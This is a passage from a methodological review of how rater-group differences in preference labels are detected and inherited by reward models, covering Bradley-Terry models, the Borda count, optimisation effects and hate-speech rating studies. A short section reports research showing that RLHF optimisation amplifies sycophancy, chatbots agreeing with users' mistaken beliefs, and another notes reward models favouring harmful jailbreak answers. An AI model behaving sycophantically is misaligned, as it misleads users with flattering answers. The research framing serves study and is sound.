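If a developer collects only one label for each pair, a researcher can't estimate even one group's choice rate for the debt pair, let alone the difference between two groups. But length varies across thousands of pairs, so the researcher can still compare how the groups respond to length.

Suppose that, in pairs where one response is 50 words longer, native speakers choose the longer response 60 percent of the time and second-language speakers 50 percent. The 60 percent alone doesn't show that native speakers favor length, because longer responses may often be better. But if the developer assigned pairs to raters at random, longer responses were better about equally often in both groups' pairs. The difference in log-odds (0.41 for native speakers minus 0 for second-language speakers) then estimates the difference in the groups' weights on length, provided that they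 are equally consistent. This estimate will usually be a little too small, because averaging over pairs of varying quality pulls log-odds towards zero. The researcher learns that the groups treat length differently, but not which pairs show DIF.

This reasoning fails if raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did, because one group may then see more pairs in which the shorter response is better. Researchers could try to correct for quality by estimating a score for every response together with the weights. Yan shows that when there are many objects and few comparisons of each pair, the estimates of the weights are biased in a way that distorts significance tests, though the estimates of the scores are not, and derives a correction. The result assumes that each object is compared with many others, but a chatbot response is usually compared with only a few other responses to the same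 prompt. With one label per pair and a separate score for each response, the model could fit each label exactly.

### Shared pairs and anchor pairs

Matching is much easier when both groups judge the same pairs. Groups of pupils may differ in ability, but groups of raters who judge the same pair of responses face the same difference in quality, whatever it is. If the label is supposed to measure the responses, any gap between the groups' labels on that pair beyond chance is DIF.

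This also fits Bechger and colleagues' argument that researchers should look for DIF in pairs of items. With preference labels, the log-odds of choosing one response over another already measure the distance between two items, so researchers don't need to work it out from separate answers to each.

Shared pairs are useful even with only one label per group. Suppose one native speaker and one second-language speaker judge each of 1,000 pairs in which one response is 50 words longer, and they disagree on 400. In 240 of these, the native speaker chose the longer response, and in the other 160 the second-language speaker did. If the groups treated length alike and were equally consistent, each kind of disagreement should occur about 200 times, and a split as uneven as 240 to 160 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 studies. The estimated difference in log-odds is ln(240 / 160) = 0.41,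 and the 600 pairs on which the raters agreed do not affect it. An ordinary logistic regression with a free quality difference for each pair would instead give 0.81, twice the right answer, an extreme case of the bias Yan describes.

Shared material also connects groups that otherwise judge different things. Cattelan explains that researchers can combine two studies of paired comparisons only if at least one object appears in both, because otherwise they can't compare objects from one study with objects from the other. In preference data, each prompt is its own small study, because raters compare responses only with other responses to the same prompt.

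Anchor pairs, for which researchers assume something about quality or about how the groups judge it, add outside information that the labels lack. For example, suppose fact-checkers confirm that one of two equally long responses is correct and the other is wrong, and researchers assume that both groups can tell which is correct. Comparing how often each group chooses the correct response on such pairs then shows how consistent the groups are relative to each other.

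To find out which group departs from the construct, researchers need pairs of equal quality that differ in a feature. They might pad a response with 50 words of repetition and assume that its quality is unchanged. If native speakers choose the padded version 50 percent of the time and second-language speakers choose it 35 percent of the time, then second-language speakers are marking length down. If the figures are 65 and 50 percent, native speakers are overrating length. These conclusions depend on the assumption of equal quality, which may be wrong for a user who reads slowly, since 50 extra words may well make a response less helpful to them.

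### Models with characteristics of the rater

Statisticians have long had models in which choices depend on who is choosing. Cattelan illustrates one with data from 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared six European business schools in pairs and said which they would prefer for a semester abroad. The model closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses the normal curve and allows for ties. It includes features of the schools, such as their specialism, and combinations of student and school features, such as a student who knows French and a school in Paris.

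Students who knew French, Italian or Spanish were more likely to choose the school in the matching country. Among management students who know both English and French, the model predicts that 46 percent would choose London over Paris, 41 percent would choose Paris and 13 percent would have no preference. For similar students who don't know French, Cattelan's estimates imply 71 percent for London and 19 percent for Paris.

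The term for knowing French has the same form as a group's extra weight on a feature, but it isn't DIF here, because the students said where they themselves wanted to go, and someone who speaks French has good reason to prefer Paris. If the students had instead judged which school teaches better, the same estimate would have been evidence of DIF.

Such models grow quickly as features are added. Ten features of a response and eight characteristics of a rater make 80 combinations, and if none of them mattered, about four would still be significant at the 5 percent level. The software in *BTLLasso* (Schauberger and Tutz, 2017) penalises the size of the estimates, so that weak effects shrink to exactly zero and drop out of the model. It can also include an order effect for the lean towards the first position. The penalty removes small real effects along with the accidental ones, so the absence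 of a group term from the final model is only weak evidence that the groups judge alike.

Penalties also keep scores finite. Without one, a response that wins all its comparisons gets an infinitely high score, and such winning records are common when each response appears only a few times. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe a common remedy that treats 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7. In their simulations it worked well when the pairs were random. But when the schedule kept matching objects with similar records, which makes each comparison more informative, the remedy left substantial bias in the scores. If a developer matched responses by record for one group of raters and at random for another, the groups might appear to differ in consistency when they did not.

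Both approaches require researchers to specify the groups or characteristics in advance. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, let the data determine the groups. Their method fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone and tests whether the scores change with any of the raters' characteristics. If they do, it splits the raters where the change is greatest, for instance at age 45, fits a new model to each group, and repeats until it finds no further significant change. The result is a tree with a separate set of scores at the end of each branch. Cattelan notes that in large samples researchers have to set a strict significance level and a minimum group size, or the tree will keep splitting on differences that don't matter.

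RDocumentation's *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models* describes a software package that contains both Bradley-Terry trees and "Rasch trees", which apply the same idea to exams. Test researchers use Rasch trees to detect DIF. For preference labels, a split between native and second-language speakers would indicate that the groups score the responses differently, but not whether length or some other feature was the reason. The method also needs many raters to judge each response, because every branch of the tree has its own score for every response.

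If nobody recorded the raters' characteristics, researchers can fit a latent class model, which groups raters by the pattern of their choices. This requires several labels from each rater, and the resulting groups may not correspond to language or education.

### DIF tests for forced-choice questionnaires

Psychologists have developed formal DIF tests for forced-choice personality questionnaires, whose answers look much like preference labels. Respondents choose which statement describes them better, for example "I finish what I start" or "I enjoy meeting people", rather than rating how far they agree with each one. This makes it harder to give a flattering answer to everything. The Thurstonian item response model assumes that each statement's appeal to the respondent depends on a trait such as conscientiousness, and that the respondent picks the statement with the most appeal.

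A set of statements shows DIF if people with the same traits but from different groups choose differently. *Detecting DIF in Multidimensional Forced Choice Measures*, a 2021 simulation study, tested for DIF in sets of three statements. It compared the groups' thresholds, which shift the choice towards one statement, and their loadings, which determine how strongly the choice depends on the trait. One strategy was to start from a model that lets the groups differ everywhere except in an anchor, and then test each set. Its chance of detecting DIF came close to 100 percent. The alternative was to start from a model that assumes no differences between the groups.

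As in exams, the result depends on a sound anchor. In the 2021 simulations, the researchers knew which sets had DIF, which is unlikely in practice. *Detecting DIF in Forced-Choice Assessments* therefore set out a new simulation in which some sets with DIF are wrongly included in the anchor. In *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments*, the editor's record of that paper's peer review, Montoya (2024) considered it almost certain that a wrong anchor would make the tests less accurate. A reviewer thought it more useful to find out when researchers need to be most careful. Montoya also asked why the free strategy had done so poorly with large samples in the 2021 study, which suggests that its high detection rate does not fully describe its performance. The new simulation covers only uniform DIF.

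These tests come closer to a formal DIF test of pairwise choices than the models with rater characteristics do, but they measure the rater. They would suit a researcher who wanted to measure a trait of the raters, such as their taste for short answers, and check whether certain pairs measure it differently in two groups. They also assume that everyone answers the same questions, so developers would have to show all raters a fixed set of pairs.

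### Planting an irrelevant feature

Examiners sometimes grade by comparative judgement, comparing pupils' work directly instead of adding up marks. Researchers then turn the comparisons into scores with a Bradley-Terry or similar model. Like annotators asked which response is "more helpful", the judges mostly decide for themselves what makes one piece of work better. When researchers asked judges for their reasons, the judges mainly cited relevant qualities. But judges may be unaware of their improper reasons, or may know they are improper and not mention them.

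Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested this by changing one irrelevant feature in each of 40 physical education exam papers. The papers came from a national exam for 16-year-olds in which spelling did not count. In ten papers they tidied up crossings-out and stray text. In another ten they corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar. In ten more they replaced some zero-mark answers with blanks. Volunteers copied out both versions of each of these 30 papers by hand, so that only the chosen feature differed. The last ten papers were hard to read, so a volunteer copied each one in clearer handwriting.

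The ten judges were experienced examiners who did not know about the changes. Each ranked 20 packs of four papers from best to worst, which amounts to 120 comparisons, and saw only one version of any altered paper. The packs also contained papers from the previous year. The researchers estimated a score for each version and converted the differences into exam marks, at roughly five marks per logit on a 60-mark paper:

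| Change to the paper | Change in score (logits) | Approximate marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier appearance | +0.19 | +1.0 | 0.78 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | +1.3 | 0.44 |
| Clearer handwriting | +0.93 | +4.7 | 0.054 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −1.04 | −5.2 | 0.026 |

An examiner who followed the mark scheme would give a blank and a wrong answer the same zero, yet the blanks lowered a paper's rank by the equivalent of about five marks. Bramley's (2009) earlier experiment with chemistry papers, which Chambers and Cunningham took as their model, also found that blanks lowered a paper's rank. That effect was about two marks and not statistically significant. Because both results are in the same direction, the effect is fairly likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. The 2022 study ran four tests, so a cautious threshold for significance would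 be 0.0125, and none of its results meets it.

The evidence that tidiness doesn't matter is fairly weak. With only ten papers, the 95 percent interval for the effect of tidier appearance runs from about −1.3 to +1.7 logits, so the true effect could be as large as eight marks. It is debatable whether handwriting was irrelevant, because judges can't give credit for an answer they can't read. Several judges said this when the researchers asked them to think aloud.

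The judges agreed well enough to pass the usual statistical checks, and the scores were reasonably reliable (0.8, where 1 is perfect). But their agreement seems to have come partly from a shared dislike of blanks.

The experiment had a single group of judges, so it estimated how much weight they gave a feature but did not test for DIF. To test for DIF, researchers would give the same altered pairs to two groups of raters and compare the effects. Chatbot responses would suit this design well, since researchers can easily lengthen a response, simplify its wording or add bullet points without changing the facts. If the change is irrelevant to quality, they can estimate each group's weight separately and determine which group departs from the construct.

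Chambers and Cunningham also describe a study that did compare groups. Davies and colleagues (2021) had expert mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians judge written explanations of what a mathematical proof is. The two groups' scores correlated only modestly, and the non-mathematicians' choices did not produce a reliable ranking. In the model's terms, the non-mathematicians probably had low consistency. Unreliable scores can't correlate highly with anything, so the modest correlation is not good evidence that the groups valued different features.

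### How many labels a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect that native speakers choose the longer response 60 percent of the time and second-language speakers 50 percent of the time. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of finding the gap if it exists. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 labels per group.

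The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting the larger gap in the debt example, 69 against 55 percent, takes about 185 labels per group, while detecting a gap of 55 against 50 percent takes about 1,560.

The formula assumes that the labels are independent, as they would be if each came from a different rater. In practice, raters often give dozens of labels each, and Cattelan considers it more realistic to treat one person's choices as related. Someone who likes short responses will keep choosing them. If each rater gives m labels, and r is the correlation between two labels from the same rater, researchers have to multiply the number of labels by

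1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 1,330 labels from 27 raters. At a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 2,270 labels from 46 raters. Collecting more labels from the same people helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of labels from 30 raters per group would be enough, because 30 people are too small a sample of the group, however precisely their own tastes are measured.

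These figures are for a single comparison, either of one pair that everyone judges or of one feature across many pairs. Testing each of 1,000 pairs for DIF, with a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely, would take about 1,180 independent labels per group for every pair, or more than two million in total. To separate a dislike of length from low consistency, researchers have to check whether the gap between the groups is larger on some kinds of pairs than on others. Detecting a 10-point difference between two such gaps takes roughly 3,000 independent labels across both groups, about four times as many as detecting a single 10-point gap.

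## What a reward model learns from labels pooled across groups

Developers usually train a reward model on pooled labels, which combine the choices of all rater groups with no record of who made them. When two groups choose differently on the same pair, the model still gives each response a single score, which is determined by the Bradley-Terry loss.

### One pair and two groups

Suppose native speakers prefer the accurate response about the debt to the readable one with log-odds of 1.5, so they choose it 82 percent of the time. Second-language speakers have log-odds of −0.5 and choose it 38 percent of the time. If native speakers supply 70 percent of the labels, the pooled choice rate is

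p = 0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.378 = 0.686.

Write d for the score of the accurate response minus the score of the readable one. Over many labels, the average loss is

L(d) = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d).

The slope of this function is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. This gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.686 / 0.314) ≈ 0.78.

The model therefore learns the log-odds of the average choice rate. The average of the two groups' log-odds is higher, at 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.90.

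This derivation assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit any choice rate and has enough labels to do so. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves that a neural network trained with this loss approaches the true choice probabilities as the number of labels grows, provided that the true scores vary smoothly with the content of the responses. In practice, developers typically compare each response only once, so the model must estimate the choice rate for one pair from similar pairs.

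The ranking depends on who supplies the labels. If native speakers supply a share s, the pooled rate is one half when 0.818s + 0.378(1 − s) = 0.5, which gives s ≈ 0.28. Below 28 percent, the readable response gets the higher score, even though each group's preferences stay the same. If the model averaged log-odds instead, the ranking would reverse at 25 percent.

The pooled preference depends on how consistently each group labels, as well as on how many labels it supplies. Suppose each group supplies half of the labels. Native speakers judge the accurate response to be better by 0.5, and second-language speakers judge the other response to be better by 0.5, but native speakers are four times as consistent. The log-odds of choosing the accurate response are then 4 × 0.5 = 2 for native speakers and −0.5 for second-language speakers. The accurate response is chosen in (0.881 + 0.378) / 2 = 63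 percent of the pooled comparisons. Second-language speakers would have to supply more than 76 percent of the labels for the other response to be chosen more often.

Very strong preferences add little more than strong ones to the pooled choice rate, because no rater can choose a response more than 100 percent of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80 percent of the raters and choose the response about the grant with log-odds of −1, while the other 20 percent need the information and choose it with log-odds of 6. The average log-odds are 0.4 in favour of the grant response, but raters choose it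 only 41 percent of the time, so the reward model gives it the lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving strong preferences more weight would let a few people with extreme preferences decide what the chatbot does.

### Why one set of scores cannot fit both groups

The Bradley-Terry model allows raters to disagree only in a particular way. An earlier, longer version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Each response has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow the same logistic distribution for every pair of responses. A group that marks down long responses breaks the last assumption, because its bias depends on which response is longer.

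*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent the pooled preferences of groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. Suppose there are three explanations of the debt, each 50 words longer than the last. Half of the raters choose the longer of two neighbouring versions with log-odds of 2, and the other half don't care about length. Together, they choose the longer neighbour 69 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.80. The longest version should then score 1.60 above the shortest, and raters should choose it 83 percent of the time. But they choose it only 74 percent of the time, because half of them are still indifferent. No three scores fit all of these rates, so training has to compromise between them.

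### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify the compromise that a reward model learns from pooled labels. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. Their main theorem is that a reward model trained with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the response to another.

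Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the scores with the lowest loss rank responses by their average win rate against all the responses they could face. At the lowest loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate.

Now add a third response to the debt question, a vague one that tells the user to ask the bank. Suppose 60 percent of raters are native speakers, who all rank the accurate response first, the readable one second and the vague one last. The other 40 percent are second-language speakers, who rank the readable response first, the vague one second and the accurate one last. Each row of the table shows how often raters choose that response over the others:

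| | Over accurate | Over readable | Over vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Readable | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the readable response gets the highest score, about 0.31 above the accurate one, even though a majority prefers the accurate response to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. Without the vague response, which nobody ranks first, the order of the other two would reverse, and the accurate one would score 0.41 higher than the readable one.

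The theorem holds for unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues also state it for other ways of sampling, weighting each opponent by how often it appears. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer collects. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two groups of equal size, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, however many labels there are.

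Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as the raters' average valuations if the raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition fails when raters give different weights to length. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from anonymous comparisons alone.

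In later work, Halpern and colleagues note that many developers depart from these conditions by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a voting rule named after Copeland. Under this rule, the accurate response in the example above would come first, but a group that is in the minority on every pair would have no influence on the ranking.

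Adding near copies of a response can also change the scores of the others, so a chatbot that keeps producing the same answer in different words can affect the ranking. Real reward models can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, some models will rank one response below another even if every rater prefers the first. Some newer methods avoid scores. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, trains a chatbot directly to produce responses that raters prefer to those of any alternative chatbot.

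### How a group's weight on a feature enters the scores

Because a reward model has to generalise, a group's treatment of length can affect responses that the group never saw. In the earlier debt example, native speakers' weight on 50 extra words was 0 and second-language speakers' was −0.6. When choices are fairly close, the sigmoid curve is almost straight, so averaging choice rates is nearly the same as averaging log-odds. If second-language speakers supply 30 percent of the labels, the model learns a weight of roughly

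0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18.

For the pair in that example, with a quality difference of 0.8, the approximation gives a score difference of 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62, and the exact pooled calculation gives 0.61.

If native speakers instead had a weight of +0.6, the two groups' weights would cancel to zero when equal numbers of labels from each were pooled, even though the labels have strong DIF.

### How optimisation enlarges a small weight

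A weight of −0.18 looks harmless, since it lowers the chance of choosing the longer of two equally good responses only from 50 to about 46 percent. But optimising the chatbot against the reward model can enlarge its effect. In an idealised version of this training,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where a larger β means stronger optimisation, or a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model has two equally good answers to a prompt, one 50 words longer than the other, and gives each half of the time. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by e^(0.18β). The chatbot then gives the shorter answer 54 percent of the time with β = 1, 71 percent with β = 5, and 97 percent with β = 20. It has almost abandoned the longer answer, although 70 percent of the labels came from people who didn't mind the length.

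Developers can also use best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues point out that only the order of the scores matters for methods of this kind. If the two answers above are the only options, the highest-scoring of four attempts is the shorter answer 94 percent of the time, and a weight of −0.001 would give the same result. When answers also differ in quality, the size of the weight matters, because it determines how much worse a shorter answer can be and still get the higher score.

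*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × score) among the starting model's responses. With weak optimisation (small β), this means that responses with the behaviour score higher on average. With strong optimisation (large β), a few responses with exceptionally high scores can reverse the direction of the change. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way, because there is little variation to select from.

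They tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that a gap in scores predicts how optimisation will change a chatbot's behaviour, but the experiment didn't trace the gap to particular raters or groups.

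### A test of inheritance

To show that a reward model has inherited a group's treatment of length, researchers need to establish that its scores change with length when intended quality is held fixed, and that the size of this change depends on each group's share of the training labels.

Researchers could start with pairs that both groups have labelled, and use the labels to estimate how differently the groups treat length. They would then train several reward models on these same pairs, changing only the proportion of labels that comes from each group. Finally, they would score new test pairs in which one response is a padded copy of the other. With the same weights of 0 and −0.6, the pooled derivation predicts these results:

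| Labels from second-language speakers | Raters who choose the padded version | Change in score for 50 extra words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 46% | −0.18 |
| 50% | 43% | −0.29 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 100% | 35% | −0.60 |

A real reward model wouldn't match these numbers exactly, but its scores should move in this direction. Training runs vary by chance, so researchers should repeat each one. They could also check the result by shuffling the group labels among the raters and training again. The change in score should then no longer depend on the share of raters labeled as second-language speakers.

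An audit of a single finished model can't replace this test, even if the audit finds that the model's rankings of pairs match one group's more often than the other's.

### Other causes of the same pattern

A reward model may already favour certain answers before it sees any preference labels, because developers build it from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and examined how the models scored every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

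To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training and then narrowed, but it never closed with about 77,000 labels. Closing it seemed to take roughly 100,000 labels or more. In another experiment, with a third model family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 labels. This is strong evidence that two reward models can differ in their values even when trained on labels from the same raters, though the evidence comes mostly from one-word answers.

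A test of inheritance therefore has to use the same base model throughout, and ideally repeat the whole comparison with a second base model. Researchers should also increase the second group's share by replacing the first group's labels rather than adding more. Adding labels would increase the total number as well as the share, and the base model's influence may fade as the total grows.

Differences in the prompts can mislead researchers here, just as they can when researchers compare the labels. If second-language speakers labelled more pairs in which the shorter answer really was better, adding their labels would teach the model to favour short answers even if both groups judged every pair alike. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that raters who write their own prompts may prefer responses that agree with their mistaken beliefs. If so, and the groups hold different mistaken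 beliefs, their labels would differ for that reason too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness labels. The model trained on both did so on 25 percent, an intermediate result that the theory would suggest. But the two sets of labels differed in both the instructions raters received and the pairs they judged, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

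Unequal noise is harder to rule out, because it persists even when both groups label the same pairs. Suppose both groups overrate a response by 0.3 when it is 50 words longer, but second-language speakers are only a quarter as consistent. As their share of the labels rises from zero to one half, the model's weight on length falls from 0.30 to about 0.19. The groups have the same taste, but the model looks as if it is learning to dislike long answers. Other score differences shrink too, which indicates that noise is responsible. Two responses of equal length that differ in quality by 1.00 would be scored about 0.60 apart. Researchers should therefore measure the weight on length relative to the weight on quality, because this ratio stays about the same here but changes if the groups really treat length differently.

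The correction is only approximate, since noise can also change which group prevails. In Shirali and colleagues' example, when all three responses are equally common, doubling the noise in everyone's choices reverses the order of the top two. Noise and bias may also vary with a rater's circumstances. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in a rater's state as a separate source of bias that a reward model can learn. If one group did most of its rating at the end of a long shift, researchers could mistake the effect of the shift for a difference between the groups. They can reduce this risk by giving both groups the same working conditions and asking some raters to judge the same pairs again on another day.

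## Rating-scale studies: rater groups and repeated judgements

The closest applications so far of formal DIF methods to groups of raters come from hate speech research. In these studies, people rated single social media comments on a scale instead of choosing between two AI responses, so the results don't apply directly to preference labels. A rater's general harshness affects ratings but cancels out in a pairwise choice. But a rater who is harsher towards one kind of comment than another should show the same tendency when comparing the two, so differences in harshness between kinds of comment matter most for preference labels.

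### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose a rater has to say how far he agrees that a comment is insulting. His answer depends on the comment, but also on the question and on how readily he takes such things as insults. The many-facet Rasch model separates these influences. It describes how a rater chooses between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log-odds of the higher answer = comment score − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold.

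The comment score is how hateful the comment is. Item difficulty is how hateful a comment has to be before raters give high answers to a particular question, so "Does it call for killing members of the group?" is more difficult than "Is it disrespectful?". Severity is how reluctant a rater is to call a comment hateful. The threshold is the size of the step between two adjacent answers on the scale.

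For example, take a comment with a score of 1.5 and an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. A rater with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 0.6 and is 1.8 times as likely to choose "strongly agree" as "agree". A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of −0.4 and is 0.67 times as likely.

In this basic form, each rater is equally severe towards every comment. Researchers test for differential rater functioning by letting a rater's severity depend on the kind of comment.

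### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The two main studies use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, rated by 11,143 people. Its designers defined the construct as a scale from supportive speech through bias and hostility to calls for genocide, then wrote ten items to cover it. Nine items have five possible answers and ask about sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacks or defends a group. The tenth asks whether the comment is hate speech, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear".

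Raters also marked which groups each comment was about, and could report their own race, education, income, politics and other characteristics. Researchers can therefore compare how raters with different characteristics rate comments about different groups.

### Do raters treat comments about their own group differently?

*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) starts with an abusive comment about a Black woman that more than 50 people rated. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white raters did, but the two groups agreed on how violent it was. One comment is not enough to show differential rater functioning, because Black raters might rate all comments as more abusive.

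The researchers therefore fitted the many-facet Rasch model twice, once to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and once to 7,333 ratings of comments about white people. They kept the item difficulties the same in both, so the ten items served as the anchor. Each rater who had rated both kinds of comment, 4,276 people in all, then had two severities. The researchers call the difference between them the rater's lean:

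lean = severity towards comments about white people − severity towards comments about Black people.

A rater with a positive lean sees hatefulness more readily in comments about Black people. The median lean was 0.35 among Black raters and −0.03 among white raters, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.0001). For the median Black rater, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful comment about white people. For the median white rater, the odds were 0.97 times as high.

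If these leans carried over to a choice between two equally hateful comments, one of them about Black people, the median Black rater would pick that comment as the more hateful one 59 percent of the time, and the median white rater 49 percent. Detecting a gap of about this size takes 385 independent labels per group.

Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation. For instance, liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people. Leans did not differ significantly by education or income, and the researchers did not compare raters by native language. The education result covers only how graduates and school leavers treated comments about Black people relative to comments about white people. The two groups could still differ in how they treat sarcasm or swearing.

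Sachdeva and colleagues ran two other tests. First, they fitted a single model with a separate adjustment for each rater on each kind of comment. Most of these adjustments were not significantly different from zero, but a larger share of Black raters than of white raters were more sensitive to comments about Black people, and the reverse was true for comments about white people. Second, they used 55,603 ratings to estimate an adjustment for every combination of eight racial groups of raters and eight racial groups that comments were about. Adding these 64 adjustments clearly improved the model's fit.

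In this last test, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group. A cautious significance threshold for eight such comparisons would be about 0.006. Only the results for white raters (p = 0.0001) and Black raters (p = 0.0007) meet it. The three tests use overlapping ratings, so they aren't independent, but they are still good evidence of a modest average difference between Black and white raters.

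They are much less informative about any individual. The 4,276 raters each rated fewer than two comments about white people on average, so the estimate of a single rater's lean is very rough. This probably explains part of the wide spread of leans within both groups.

### What the hate speech tests cannot separate

The tests can estimate only the gap between the groups, as with two groups' weights on length, so they do not show which group is right. The medians of 0.35 and −0.03 could just as well be 0.38 and 0, or 0 and −0.38.

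Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they don't think hate speech has a correct rating to compare against. They still recommend that developers train the majority group, where necessary, to match the minority's sensitivity, because the majority lacks the minority's experience. This may be good advice, but it depends on the view that the minority is better placed to recognise hate speech, which the ratings cannot confirm.

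The gap also has several possible causes. Black raters may recognise insults that white raters miss. They may interpret a question about disrespect as being about how members of the group would feel, while white raters interpret it as being about what the writer intended. Or both groups may understand the comment and the question in the same way but disagree about how bad the insult is. These would be differences in ability, interpretation and values, respectively. The researchers did not ask raters for their reasons.

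Comments about Black people may also differ from comments about white people in other ways. If they contain more slurs, for example, the lean could reflect how raters treat slurs. Differences in how consistently raters answer could also produce a lean, because the Rasch model assumes that every rater's answers follow a comment's hatefulness equally closely. If comments about Black people are more hateful on average, raters whose answers follow hatefulness more closely will seem especially sensitive to them.

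A further complication is that the researchers sorted the comments by whom the raters said they were about. Raters agreed only moderately on this (0.67 for race, where 1 is perfect agreement). If Black and white raters disagree about which comments are about Black people, the comparison may partly reflect that disagreement.

Finally, these tests concern kinds of comment, not the questions raters answered. The researchers gave each question the same difficulty for all raters, so they did not test whether, for example, "dehumanising" means something different to Black and white raters. Such a difference would be closer to the case of Ana and Tomas, who read "more helpful" differently.

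### Language models in place of human raters

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did test the items, but it compared people with language models rather than one group of people with another. Developers increasingly use language models to judge text, including the output of other models. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same ten questions about comments from the corpus. They fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how severe each model was on that scale.

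All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Their severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so their odds of moving up to a more hateful answer were 1.2 to 3.6 times those of a rater with zero severity. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe and so closer to people (r = 0.52, p ≈ 0.0015). But many of these models came from the same few companies, so they are not independent cases, and the correlation does not show that capability is the cause.

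Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each model's severity to vary by item, which gave 90 adjustments. Thirty were significant at a threshold of 10 percent, where chance alone would produce about nine. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, and they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

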